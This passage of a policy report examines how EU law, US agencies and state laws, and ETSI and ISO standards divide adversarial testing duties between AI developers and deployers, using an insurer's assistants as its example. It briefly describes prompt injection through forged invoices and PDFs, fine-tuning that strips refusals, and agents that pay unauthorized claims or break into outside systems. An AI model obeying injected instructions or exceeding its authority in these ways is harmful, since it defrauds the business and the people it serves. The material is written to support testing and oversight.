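The provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model, tool or service for it must also agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. This rule exempts free and open-source tools, but not general-purpose models released on the same terms. If the insurer built the pricing assistant on a model downloaded from Hugging Face, it would apparently need a written agreement with the model's developer, even if the two had never been in contact, and the Act does not explain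 how to get one.

Under the amendments, a company that breaches either of these duties to cooperate risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and mid-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. These fines are separate from compensation for anyone the system harms, which depends on contracts and on laws such as the EU Product Liability Directive.

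### The one-third threshold for changed models

Article 25 concerns high-risk systems, but a business that fine-tunes a general-purpose model could also become the provider of a new model, with the duties in Article 53. The Act does not specify how large the change must be. In its guidelines, the Commission looks for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats training that uses more than one third of the original model's training computation as an indication of such a change.

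The insurer's fine-tuned assistant shows how high this threshold is. Suppose that the original model has 70 billion parameters and that the data team trains it on 100 million tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word, so this would be about 100,000 claim files of 750 words each.) Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token: two to calculate the model's prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The fine-tuning therefore takes

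6 × (70 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^6) = 4.2 × 10^19 operations.

If the developer trained the original model on 15 trillion tokens, the same formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 operations. The threshold is one third of that, or 2.1 × 10^24, which is about 50,000 times the number of operations in the insurer's run. To reach it, the insurer would have to train the model on five trillion tokens, far more text than any insurer has.

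Some developers don't disclose how much computation they used. If the insurer doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the European Commission substitutes one third of the general thresholds, which is about 3.3 × 10^22 operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10^24 for one with systemic risk. Even the lower figure is about 800 times the computation in the insurer's run.

Repeated fine-tuning could matter in that case. The law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the guidelines do not settle whether successive modifications add up. If they do, an insurer that retrained its model every day would pass the lower substitute threshold in a little over two years. Orrick advises businesses to keep a running total, which takes almost no effort.

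The insurer would still be subject to these rules if it used the model only internally. The Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights, and deciding claims meets both conditions.

### Does computation measure the right thing?

The fine-tuning experiments showed that the amount of computation used to change a model is a poor measure of how much safety it has lost. Cao and colleagues used 1,600 examples. Even at 1,000 tokens each, these would amount to about a sixtieth of the insurer's training data, which would itself have to be tens of thousands of times larger to reach the threshold.

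The Commission set a high threshold because it expects so much further training to change a model significantly, so that new documentation makes sense. It also wants to spare the thousands of businesses that adapt models. In its questions and answers on the guidelines, it presents the threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models without "excessive regulatory burden". These reasons have little to do with refusals. The Commission concedes that few modifications may reach the threshold today. It calls the criterion forward-looking, because businesses will use more computation over time, and says that its approach may change.

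The objection is factually correct, but lowering the threshold would improve safety less than one might expect. If the insurer became the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model, its duties would cover only the modification. It would have to document its changes, the new data it used, and the results of any evaluation. It would not have to check whether the model still refused harmful requests, since adversarial testing is compulsory only for models with systemic risk. To catch safety regressions, a rule would have to require testing after fine-tuning, regardless of how much computation was used.

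The gap is more serious for models with systemic risk. If a developer has released such a model's parameters, someone could download them and remove the model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it. If computation were the only test, that person would have no duties under Article 55, even though the change had made the model more dangerous.

The Commission's two explanations of the one-third threshold differ. On one page, it calls the threshold an indicative criterion for a significant change, which may be a change in systemic risk, so someone who removes a model's safeguards could count as a provider even below the threshold. On the other page, it says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed one third. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation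 of the Act.

For changes below the threshold, it isn't clear that anyone has to update the model's documentation. Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes others make. But the Act doesn't require a modifier to tell that provider about them, so Orrick recommends that developers use their licences to require reports of fine-tuning. The official documentation for the insurer's claims model may therefore describe an earlier version than the one the insurer runs.

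### What applies now, and what comes later

The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards were late and several countries had not set up the authorities to enforce the rules. The amending regulation that postponed them came into force on 27 July.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight of the banned practices; measures to support staff knowledge of AI |
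| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for those providers; disclosure duties for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material; end of the extra time for marking AI-generated content from older systems |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
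| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, including health insurance pricing |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems that public authorities use |

Articles 25 and 26 are part of the high-risk rules, which apply from December 2027. Until then, a deployer cannot become a provider in the ways these articles describe, or claim the original provider's help.

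The ban that took effect this week comes closest to requiring ordinary businesses to do adversarial testing. It covers providers of any system that can generate the forbidden images, even if nobody intended it to. A provider breaks the law if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without much technical work, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The recitals, which explain the law's aims, add that the safeguards must "demonstrably" prevent such output or make it sufficiently unlikely, and must account for foreseeable attempts to bypass them.

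A clothes shop that builds a virtual fitting room on another company's image model, for example, is a provider, and it needs evidence that customers cannot easily use the tool to undress someone in a photograph. The obvious way to get that evidence is to try to make the tool do so. The shop should take legal advice first, particularly about tests for child sexual abuse material. The recitals recognise red teaming as a legitimate reason to use a system in this way, but only within the defences that national criminal law allows.

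A business that merely deploys such a tool breaks the ban only if it uses the tool to make such images. The ban does not affect the insurer's assistants, because they produce text.

The amendments also clarify that if a high-risk system is on the market or in service before the rules apply, neither its provider nor its deployers have to meet them unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers every later copy of the same type and model. The insurer could avoid the testing duties indefinitely if it put the pricing assistant into service in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design.

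That would be a risky way to save money. The insurer's ageing model would be exposed to new attacks, and any redesign thorough enough to stop them could count as a significant change. The insurer would then have to meet all the requirements at once, with no earlier test reports to build on.

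## What do US agencies and state laws say about testing by deployers?

No general US federal law requires businesses to test the AI systems they deploy. Federal agencies publish voluntary guidance instead, much of it still in draft. Some states have passed their own laws. In Texas, a business that breaks the state's AI law can avoid a penalty if it discovered the violation through adversarial testing.

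### NIST's framework and its generative AI profile

NIST, the US standards institute, published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and is meant for organisations involved at any stage of an AI system's life, including those that deploy or operate one. It groups their work under four headings: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (describe the system, its setting and its risks), measure (test it) and manage (act on the results).

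An organisation that follows the framework shows that its system works in conditions similar to real use. It also evaluates the system's security and records the test material, measures and tools. People who did not build the system take part in regular assessments. Someone decides whether to deploy the system, and the organisation documents the remaining risks to buyers and users.

In July 2024 NIST added the *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1), which applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It describes 12 risks and suggests more than 200 actions. Several of these actions address gaps the insurer found in its suppliers' testing, including red-teaming a system for prompt injection and verifying that fine-tuning has not compromised safety and security controls. NIST also suggests reassessing a model after fine-tuning it or connecting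 it to a document search, and whenever a business uses someone else's model for a purpose the first tests did not cover. At least one of these situations applies to each of the insurer's three assistants.

For purchased models, the profile recommends checking suppliers beforehand, monitoring them afterwards and planning for their failures. It also warns that tests before deployment may not reflect the setting where people will use the system, and that a good score on an exam written for humans doesn't prove a model is reliable in the subject tested.

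The profile's main weakness is that it doesn't divide the work between companies. It labels each action by type of task, such as deployment or testing, but a supplier and its customer can each conclude that the other should do the red teaming. It also sets no pass mark or minimum number of trials, so an insurer that tried 20 forged invoices and one that tried 6,000 could both report that they had followed the suggestion.

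### Why federal documents now refer to "Super Intelligence"

Newer federal documents refer to AI as "Super Intelligence" or "SI". President Trump's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), signed on 29 September 2026, directs federal agencies to use these terms in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI".

The order takes its definition of superintelligence from existing law, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set. In a federal document, the term therefore includes the insurer's tool for summarising claim files, although the technology industry usually uses it to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

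The change has little legal effect so far. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, existing regulations and contracts can keep the old words, and the statutory definition of AI still stands. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. California has told its agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". A business should therefore search official guidance for both "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence", and check that a supplier's contract doesn't treat them as different.

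### NIST's newer work on attacks and incidents

NIST is preparing more specific security guidance in the form of "overlays". An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and adjusts them to suit one kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes this as a way to build on controls that many organisations already use.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned overlays. One covers adapting and using generative AI, which would suit the insurer's bought and fine-tuned assistants. Another covers single agents, which act with limited supervision, and would suit the payment assistant. Both were still proposals when NIST updated the page on 20 October 2026. The only outline available then, from January, was for predictive AI, such as software that assesses credit applications. A business that wants controls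 for a chatbot this winter will have to choose them itself from the general catalogue.

NIST has made more progress in classifying attacks. In November it released a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST, 2026), a classification of attacks and defences that follows an edition from March 2025. The draft concentrates on attacks against agents. It sorts attacks by when they occur in a system's life and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. NIST will take comments until 18 December.

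These categories could make the insurer's test plan more precise. In the forged-invoice test, for example, the attacker acts after deployment, wants a payment, controls one document and has never seen the system prompt. The insurer should test separately for a dishonest employee who knows the system prompt. The draft's intended readers include people who deploy AI systems, but a classification of attacks can't determine which company should test for them.

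The division of duties is just as unsettled after something goes wrong. In May 2026, more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents, including attacks on AI systems and harm from their misuse or malfunction. The resulting report, IR 8621, appeared in November. NIST's summary, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users as an area for future work. If a fraudster gets money out of the payment assistant, the insurer will have the payment records, but the company hosting the model may have the only full record of what the model produced. Until there is a standard, the insurer has to agree with the host in advance on which records each will keep.

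*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published in October 2026 by the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, is more practical than the other three documents. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the practices "may also apply to deployers" of such agents.

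The practices concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. An action that results from prompt injection doesn't count, because an attacker instructed it, so a payment assistant that followed instructions in a forged invoice would fall outside the definition. If the same assistant was told to clear a backlog and paid claims it had no authority to pay, that could be a control incident. The agencies give unauthorised financial transactions as an example. The insurer needs to test for both problems because it loses money in either case.

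Several of the practices would help with both kinds of failure. Operators should give an agent only the access it needs, restrict its network connections and build a way to stop it quickly. They should also red-team these controls before relying on them, using both people and AI systems. The agencies would allow AI to carry out the attacks only where it couldn't harm critical systems if it strayed from its task. The insurer would therefore connect the payment tool to a dummy account and check that the payment cap and the off switch work.

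### What federal prosecutors will look for

A business may also have to explain its testing to a prosecutor. On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the department's AI task force, encouraged companies to limit what their AI agents may do, monitor them in real time and "welcome independent testing".

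*DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Department of Justice's guidance creates no new duties and requires no particular method of testing or record-keeping. Unplanned behaviour by an AI system does not by itself make a company criminally liable. Prosecutors considering charges may give credit for a compliance programme that matched its effort to the risks, even if it failed to prevent the misconduct. Instructing an AI system to follow the law is not enough to show that a programme works.

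According to Robinson (2026), *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, prosecutors will also consider whether a company's records give a reliable account of the instructions, warnings and decisions of its staff, and of what the system did. The memo mentions "zero data retention", an arrangement in which the model's host doesn't store prompts or outputs. The insurer might have good reason to ask for that, since claim files contain medical details. It can protect claimants' privacy this way and still answer a prosecutor's questions if it keeps its own secure logs.

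This gives a deployer a fairly weak reason to test, because the credit matters only if prosecutors are investigating a possible crime, and they decide how much to give. Bank supervisors have separate rules on purchased models, which apply to the firms they supervise even when no crime is suspected.

### The Texas defence for violations found by testing

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, in force since 1 January 2026, makes testing a legal defence but doesn't require adversarial testing. It applies to anyone who does business in the state or develops or deploys an AI system there. The law mostly bans harmful uses, such as deploying a system with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime or to discriminate unlawfully.

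Only the state's attorney general can sue under the Act, and must first give the business 60 days' notice. The business can avoid the suit by fixing the violation in that time and sending a written statement with evidence of the repair and of any policy changes needed to prevent a repeat. Otherwise, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it considers incurable. A continuing violation costs $2,000 to $40,000 a day.

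A court may not hold a business liable if it discovers the violation in one of four ways:

- through feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes a violation has occurred;
- through testing, "including adversarial testing or red-team testing";
- by following guidelines from state agencies;
- through an internal review, if the business substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk framework.

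The last item protects a business that follows NIST only if the business has also discovered the violation through an internal review. A business that finds a violation by red teaming doesn't need to show that it follows any framework. A separate defence covers a business whose system somebody else used in a prohibited way.

To rely on the testing defence, the insurer would need to prove that its testing revealed the violation, preferably before the attorney general wrote to it. It should keep the dated test plan, the attacks, the system's answers and the message in which a tester first reported the problem. If it relies on an internal review, it also needs to record which version of the framework it followed and how. The Act doesn't define "substantially complies", and NIST wrote its profile as a list of suggestions to choose from, so experts could reasonably disagree about whether a business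 had done enough. A short written reason for each suggestion the insurer skipped would strengthen its case.

A supplier's test report may help if the supplier uses it to tell the insurer about a violation, because this seems to count as developer feedback, which the Act also accepts. A report that the supplier never shared would not help, because the insurer would not have discovered anything from it.

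### What the Texas defence encourages

A business in Texas is safer if it finds its own violations before anyone else does, whereas the EU's AI Act gives deployers of high-risk systems some reason not to test thoroughly. The state attorney general also can't collect a penalty for a system that nobody has deployed, so the cheapest time to find a violation is before launch.

The defence requires the business to discover the violation but doesn't mention fixing it. Ignoring the red team's report would still be risky. Most of the bans depend on intent, and continuing to run a system the business knew was harmful would be evidence of intent. A court might also decide that the defence doesn't protect a business that left the violation unfixed.

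The focus on intent also limits the defence's value. Suppose a red team gets the payment assistant to encourage a distressed claimant to self-harm. This is a serious fault, but if the insurer never intended that result, it probably hasn't violated the Act and doesn't need the defence. The defence matters more for the few rules that don't depend on intent. For example, a breach of Texas's biometric data law, which concerns consent, also counts as a breach of the Act's biometric section. If testers discovered that a photo-checking tool was storing claimants' face measurements without consent, the insurer might be able to use the defence. The defence would cover only an action under the AI Act's penalty section, so the state could presumably still sue under the biometric law.

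The defence doesn't stop an injured customer from suing under other laws, and most of an honest insurer's risk comes from such suits. Texas also leaves insurance regulation to its Department of Insurance, and the ban on discrimination exempts insurers already subject to the state's rules on unfair insurance practices. A US insurer will therefore probably hear about testing first from its state insurance regulator.

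After a consumer complaint, the attorney general can formally demand documents from a business. The demand may cover the measures the business uses to evaluate its system, the system's known limitations and the safeguards in place after deployment. A business that had never tested its system could truthfully answer that it knew of no limitations, but it would have little else to provide.

### Colorado's repeal

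Colorado passed stronger rules in its 2024 AI Act but repealed them on 14 May 2026, weeks before they were due to apply, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The Act would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and it included a legal defence based on testing.

The old defence is still worth comparing with the Texas one, because its conditions were stricter.

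| Condition | Texas, in force | Colorado's 2024 Act, repealed |
|---|---|---|
| How the business must find the violation | Feedback, testing, state guidelines or internal review | Feedback, adversarial testing or internal review |
| Must the business fix it? | The defence does not mention this | Yes |
| Must it follow a recognised framework? | Only if it relies on internal review | Yes, in every case |

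Colorado's version was better for the people affected because it rewarded businesses for fixing problems as well as finding them. It would also have cost small businesses more, since they would have needed a full risk programme before any useful test could protect them.

The replacement, SB 26-189, covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law also drops the yearly impact assessments, which would have given deployers a regular occasion to look for faults.

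Colorado's replacement law mainly requires notice to consumers, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. If the law covers claims decisions, it could apply to the insurer's fine-tuned assistant even though a person signs off each case, because the assistant's draft may well influence the final decision. The insurer would then need records of how it used the assistant, but these would not show how the assistant behaves under attack.

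### Claims that a company cannot support

Under US consumer protection law, a company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A business takes on this duty when it advertises its AI as safe, but not if it says nothing about safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has applied this rule to AI several times.

In December 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that nobody could fool its system with a photograph or video. This was a claim about resistance to attack, and the settlement requires the company to have competent and reliable testing before it makes such a claim again. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised a tool for spotting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency alleged that the tool was right only 53%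 of the time on general text.

State authorities can bring similar cases. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the attorney general alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing. By the rule of three, supporting that figure with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 independent outputs without a severe hallucination, and a reliable way to judge each one. The settlement requires Pieces to tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products.

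The insurer could get into similar trouble by telling customers that its payment assistant is "secure against fraud". Its test with 300 forged invoices would support only a much more modest claim, and a supplier's brochure might not support any. Authorities can also hold the insurer responsible for repeating a supplier's mistaken claim, so it should ask for the tests behind a claim before copying it from the brochure into its own advertising.

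A deployer that stays silent can still face FTC action. In December 2023 the FTC acted against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition bought from vendors to look for shoplifters and had wrongly accused customers. The FTC alleged, among other failures, that Rite Aid had neither tested the technology's accuracy nor asked about it before deploying it. The settlement banned the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The case concerned ordinary errors rather than attacks, but it is the closest of these to a rule that a deployer must check what it buys.

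### What the federal bills would change

Congress is considering stricter rules, though mostly for developers. As of 4 December, none of the three main proposals was law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer, a publication on AI policy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of the most advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so the Texas defence would probably survive.

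Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A deployer might then receive a model that the government had examined but would still have to test its own system.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, could affect deployers more directly. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If the payment assistant broke into a repair shop's computer system while chasing a missing invoice, the shop might be able to claim against the model's developer, but the insurer might still be liable too. A forged invoice is a harder case because the fraudster intended the result, even though the developer and insurer did not. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so an insurer that deploys an assistant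 this winter can't rely on them.

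## Which technical standards assign testing to deployers?

The European standards body ETSI adopted the standard EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025. It divides testing between builders and deployers more clearly than EU or US law does. The company that builds an AI system must test it before releasing it, and the company that deploys the system must test it again before using it. But the standard is voluntary, so it binds a business only if a law or contract requires it.

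ETSI (2026) announced the standard in January as a security baseline for the whole supply chain. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal. Most of its testing provisions concern two roles, Developers and System Operators.

### Who counts as a Developer

A Developer is anyone responsible for creating or adapting an AI model or system, including a business that builds a product around somebody else's model. A System Operator is roughly a deployer, meaning an organisation responsible for putting an AI system into its own infrastructure or maintaining it there. Contractors who do this for other businesses are also System Operators. One organisation can be both a Developer and a System Operator.

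For the insurer's three assistants, the roles work out as follows:

- **The bought assistant.** The supplier is a Developer because it built the product. The insurer is a System Operator.
- **The fine-tuned assistant.** The insurer is both, because it adapted the model and also runs it. It is also a "Data Custodian", the standard's term for whoever controls the data a model uses.
- **The payment assistant.** The insurer is again both. It left the model unchanged but built the system around it.

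The ETSI standard sets no minimum size for an adaptation, whereas the European Commission's guidelines use a large amount of further training as the test. ETSI's approach fits the evidence on fine-tuning better, since a small training run can weaken a model's refusals, but it is unclear how it applies to small changes. On a literal reading, the insurer adapts a system even if it only types a paragraph of house rules into the settings of the bought assistant. The insurer would be wise to test any change that could affect how the assistant responds to an attack.

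Some suppliers may have no duties. The UK government says that its code of practice, which ETSI used as the starting point for its standard, probably doesn't apply to companies that sell models or components but neither develop nor deploy them. An insurer that buys through such a reseller needs to get test information from the company that built the product.

### What the standard requires and what it only recommends

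In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement for anyone who claims to follow it, while "should" marks a recommendation.

| Provision | Whom it addresses | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Test every model, application and system in a security assessment before release (5.2.5-1) | Developer | Shall |
| Test the system before deployment, with support from Developers (5.2.5-2) | System Operator | Shall |
| Use independent security testers with relevant skills (5.2.5-2.1) | Both | Should |
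| Share test findings with System Operators (5.2.5-3) | Developer | Should |
| Tell System Operators about threats that the Developer cannot resolve (5.1.3-2) | Developer | Shall |
| Re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use (5.2.3-3) | Both | Shall |
| Be able to justify, in writing, using a poorly documented or poorly secured model (5.2.3-2) | System Operator | Shall |
| Treat a major update as a new version and test it again (5.4.1-2) | Developer | Should |

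The weak point is that a deployer must test, but a developer need not share what its own tests found. The developer must disclose threats it can't resolve, which is more than the AI Act's minimum list for general-purpose models requires, but it need not disclose a fault it believes it has fixed. The insurer would still want to know about that fault, because an attack that once worked is a good one to try first.

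The meaning of "support from Developers" is also unclear. The sentence places the duty on System Operators, so a supplier that answers no questions and offers no test copy may not have broken any requirement.

The provision on testing before deployment doesn't specify the kind of testing, but other provisions make it hard for an insurer to argue that asking the assistant a few friendly questions is enough. Developers and System Operators must both make sure that systems can withstand adversarial attacks. Both must also do threat modelling, which means listing who might attack a system, how, and what damage they could do. The obvious next step is to try those attacks, though the standard sets no pass mark or number of trials.

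An insurer that follows the rule on re-running evaluations has to repeat them on the model it intends to use, so it can't simply file the scores from a model card.

The rule on poor documentation could affect many popular open-weight models, since Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often consist of general disclaimers. A business may still choose such a model, for example if no other supplier offers what it needs, but it must then assess the risk, add controls to reduce it, and share its written justification with the people who will use the system.

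The provisions on updates are weaker. The standard advises Developers to retest after a major update but does not expressly extend this advice to System Operators. Its rule on re-running evaluations arguably covers a new version, and threat modelling must address the risks of every new setting. The standard also recommends that Developers help System Operators respond to model changes, for instance by offering previews and separately numbered versions. If hosts followed this recommendation, it would largely solve the problem of silent updates to hosted models.

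### How the provisions apply to the insurer

The insurer should ask the supplier of the bought assistant for evidence of its security assessment and a list of unresolved threats. The insurer then has to run its own test, using forged letters and invoices that resemble those in real claim files. It must also tell its claims handlers, the system's "End-users", about any remaining threats. A handler who knows that a hidden instruction can remove a fraud warning from a summary has a reason to open the original file.

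The insurer has to meet both sets of duties for the fine-tuned assistant. Its data team could act as the Developer and compare the fine-tuned model with the original before releasing it to the claims department. The claims department could then test the whole assistant on realistic cases, with the data team's help. The standard doesn't require two departments, but this split would ensure that the model is not tested only by the people who built it.

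The insurer can expect less help from the company that trained the original model. ETSI acknowledges that some Developer provisions apply less to systems that involve open-source models.

A further requirement applies to the payment assistant. The AI system may have only the permissions it needs on other systems, and someone must assess the risk of granting them. The insurer would have to explain why the assistant can pay claims at all, and up to what amount. Developers must also manage the risks of functions that a system doesn't need. If the model accepts audio but customers don't have to send any, the insurer can block audio files and has one fewer kind of attack to test.

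The standard requires the insurer to tell End-users about unresolved threats, but this assistant's End-users are customers, and a few of them may be the fraudsters. The standard recommends but does not require "detailed descriptions of the risks", so a general warning that the assistant can make mistakes when it reads documents, and that people review unusual claims, is probably the better choice.

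All of these provisions concern security. The insurer could follow the testing provisions carefully and still have a fine-tuned assistant that recommends rejecting valid claims when nobody has attacked it. The insurer would need other tests to find that fault.

### From a British code to a European standard

The UK government asked for views on its proposed code between May and August 2024, and 80% of respondents endorsed it. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. The government published the code in January 2025.

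ETSI (2025) issued the first version that April as a technical specification, with 72 items under the 13 principles. The approval process for a full European standard ran from September to December. The main provisions on testing before deployment kept the British wording. The definitions changed slightly. System Operators now include organisations that only maintain a system, and notes explain how the roles relate to those in the AI Act.

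National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the ETSI standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. This gives European buyers and suppliers one document to refer to, but it doesn't make the standard law. Estonia's catalogue entry for the standard lists no related EU directive or regulation, so a business that follows it may not satisfy the AI Act.

The provisions are short, and many readers will need examples of what they mean in practice. *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which Sotiropoulos wrote for the UK government, gives several, including two that are close to the insurer's own projects.

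In the first, an organisation builds a chatbot on a hosted model. Its threat model shows that an attacker could hide instructions in an uploaded PDF, which is much the same attack as the forged invoice. Sotiropoulos suggests that the organisation should:

- add this attack to its annual penetration test;
- run automated tests for common attacks whenever the software changes;
- hire accredited outside testers to attack both the application and its connection to the model.

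The second organisation trains an open-access model further to detect fraudulent transactions. It chooses a model with no documentation because that model raises fewer false alarms than any other, and it records this reason. It scans the model's files for hidden malicious code and tests whether disguised transactions can get past the model. It also hires former members of the team that made the model to help with the testing. It then deploys the system, starting with low-risk cases. This model classifies transactions rather than writing text, but the insurer's data team could follow most of the same steps.

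The guide is less strict than the code in one place. For the chatbot, Sotiropoulos treats consulting the model provider's evaluations as an alternative to running one's own, whereas under the code both Developers and System Operators are to re-run them. A small business may have no realistic alternative to relying on the provider's evaluations, but the insurer could run its own.

Sotiropoulos also suggests giving users at least a month's notice of a model update and at least a month to try a preview. If its suppliers agreed to that, the insurer would have time to repeat its most serious attacks before each update.

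ETSI has its own version of the guide, TR 104 128. There is no agreed method for checking whether a business has met the provisions, so two assessors could disagree about whether the same testing was enough. Sotiropoulos leaves the method to standards bodies and certification companies. ETSI intends TS 104 216 to provide one, but techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reported in January 2026 that this document was still in development.

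### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. It applies to businesses that only use AI as well as to those that develop it.

An organisation that follows the standard must assign responsibilities and authority for its AI work. It must assess the risks, decide what to do about them, and consider how its systems could affect people. It must also keep records of these steps, audit itself, and have senior managers review the results.

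An annex to the standard lists controls for the organisation to choose from. One is to define and document how it will check its AI systems, including its criteria. Another is to divide responsibilities between itself and its suppliers, customers and partners. The organisation may leave out a control if it records why.

ISO/IEC 42001 therefore requires the insurer to decide who will test the payment assistant, but doesn't specify who that should be. A supplier and its customer could both hold valid certificates while each has documented that the other is responsible for adversarial testing, and an auditor who visits only one of them might never notice the conflict.

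### Standards on how to test

ISO and IEC are writing a separate series, numbered 42119, on testing AI. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) explains how to apply an older series on software testing, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI systems. A team chooses its tests based on the system's risks. According to SGS's *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 series* (2026), this part covers test processes and documentation, as well as tests of data quality and models. SGS sells certification, so it has an interest in promoting the series.

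iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) lists auditors, risk managers and companies that assemble systems among its intended readers. It could help the insurer organise a test plan, but it covers AI of every kind and is too general to use as a guide to attacking a chatbot.

Two more specific parts are still drafts, including Part 7, which will cover red teaming for any type of AI. ISS's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute, shows that the project was registered on 15 April 2025. The draft's scope includes choosing objectives and kinds of attack, and planning and carrying out the assessment. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the corresponding entry from Germany, still lists the project as an approved work item, which is an early stage. Researchers found no consensus on what AI red teaming involves,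 so even a shared definition would be progress.

Part 8 is more relevant to the insurer because it covers systems that take text and produce text. According to SmartCitiesWorld, Singapore proposed it, and experts discussed it at a meeting there in April. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* reports that a working group has prepared a draft, but the project is at the same early stage as Part 7.

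*Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, a draft from BSI, the UK's national standards body, would combine red teaming with benchmarks and explain the strengths and limits of each. It would also cover how to interpret and document results. The stated reason for the proposal is that current methods vary so much that buyers can't easily compare assessments.

The plan covers only attacks made through prompts. It leaves out data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. Data poisoning is a real threat to the insurer's fine-tuned assistant, since some of the past claims it was trained on may be fraudulent. Instructions written on a photograph of a damaged car would also seem to fall outside a standard for text-to-text systems.

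BSI explains that the proposal deliberately sets no minimum number of prompts. A supplier could therefore meet the finished standard with a test too small to detect the failures its customer is worried about.

### OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance and Singapore

While the ISO drafts are unfinished, a business can use free guidance from other organisations. OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software flaws, publishes a Top 10 list of security risks for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition lists prompt injection first, and also includes the disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", which means giving a system more access or freedom than its task requires. The payment assistant could have all three weaknesses.

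The list is a good starting point for a test plan, and Sotiropoulos uses it that way, but it doesn't specify which company should test for each type of weakness. OWASP's separate red-teaming guide is somewhat more helpful because it distinguishes tests of the model from tests of the surrounding application, the infrastructure, and the system's behaviour in use. A deployer that can't inspect a hosted model can still do much of the testing in the other three areas.

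The AI Controls Matrix, first published in 2025 by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, lists security controls and shows which parties are responsible for each. The parties are cloud companies, model providers, companies that supply the services connecting models to applications, application providers, and customers. The insurer would be a customer for the assistant it bought and an application provider for the payment assistant.

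This division is finer than ETSI's and suits a hosted system in which four companies may each control one layer. It works less well where several parties share a control, because they still have to agree on who will do what. The insurer could use the matrix as an agenda for a meeting with its suppliers and write a name beside every shared item.

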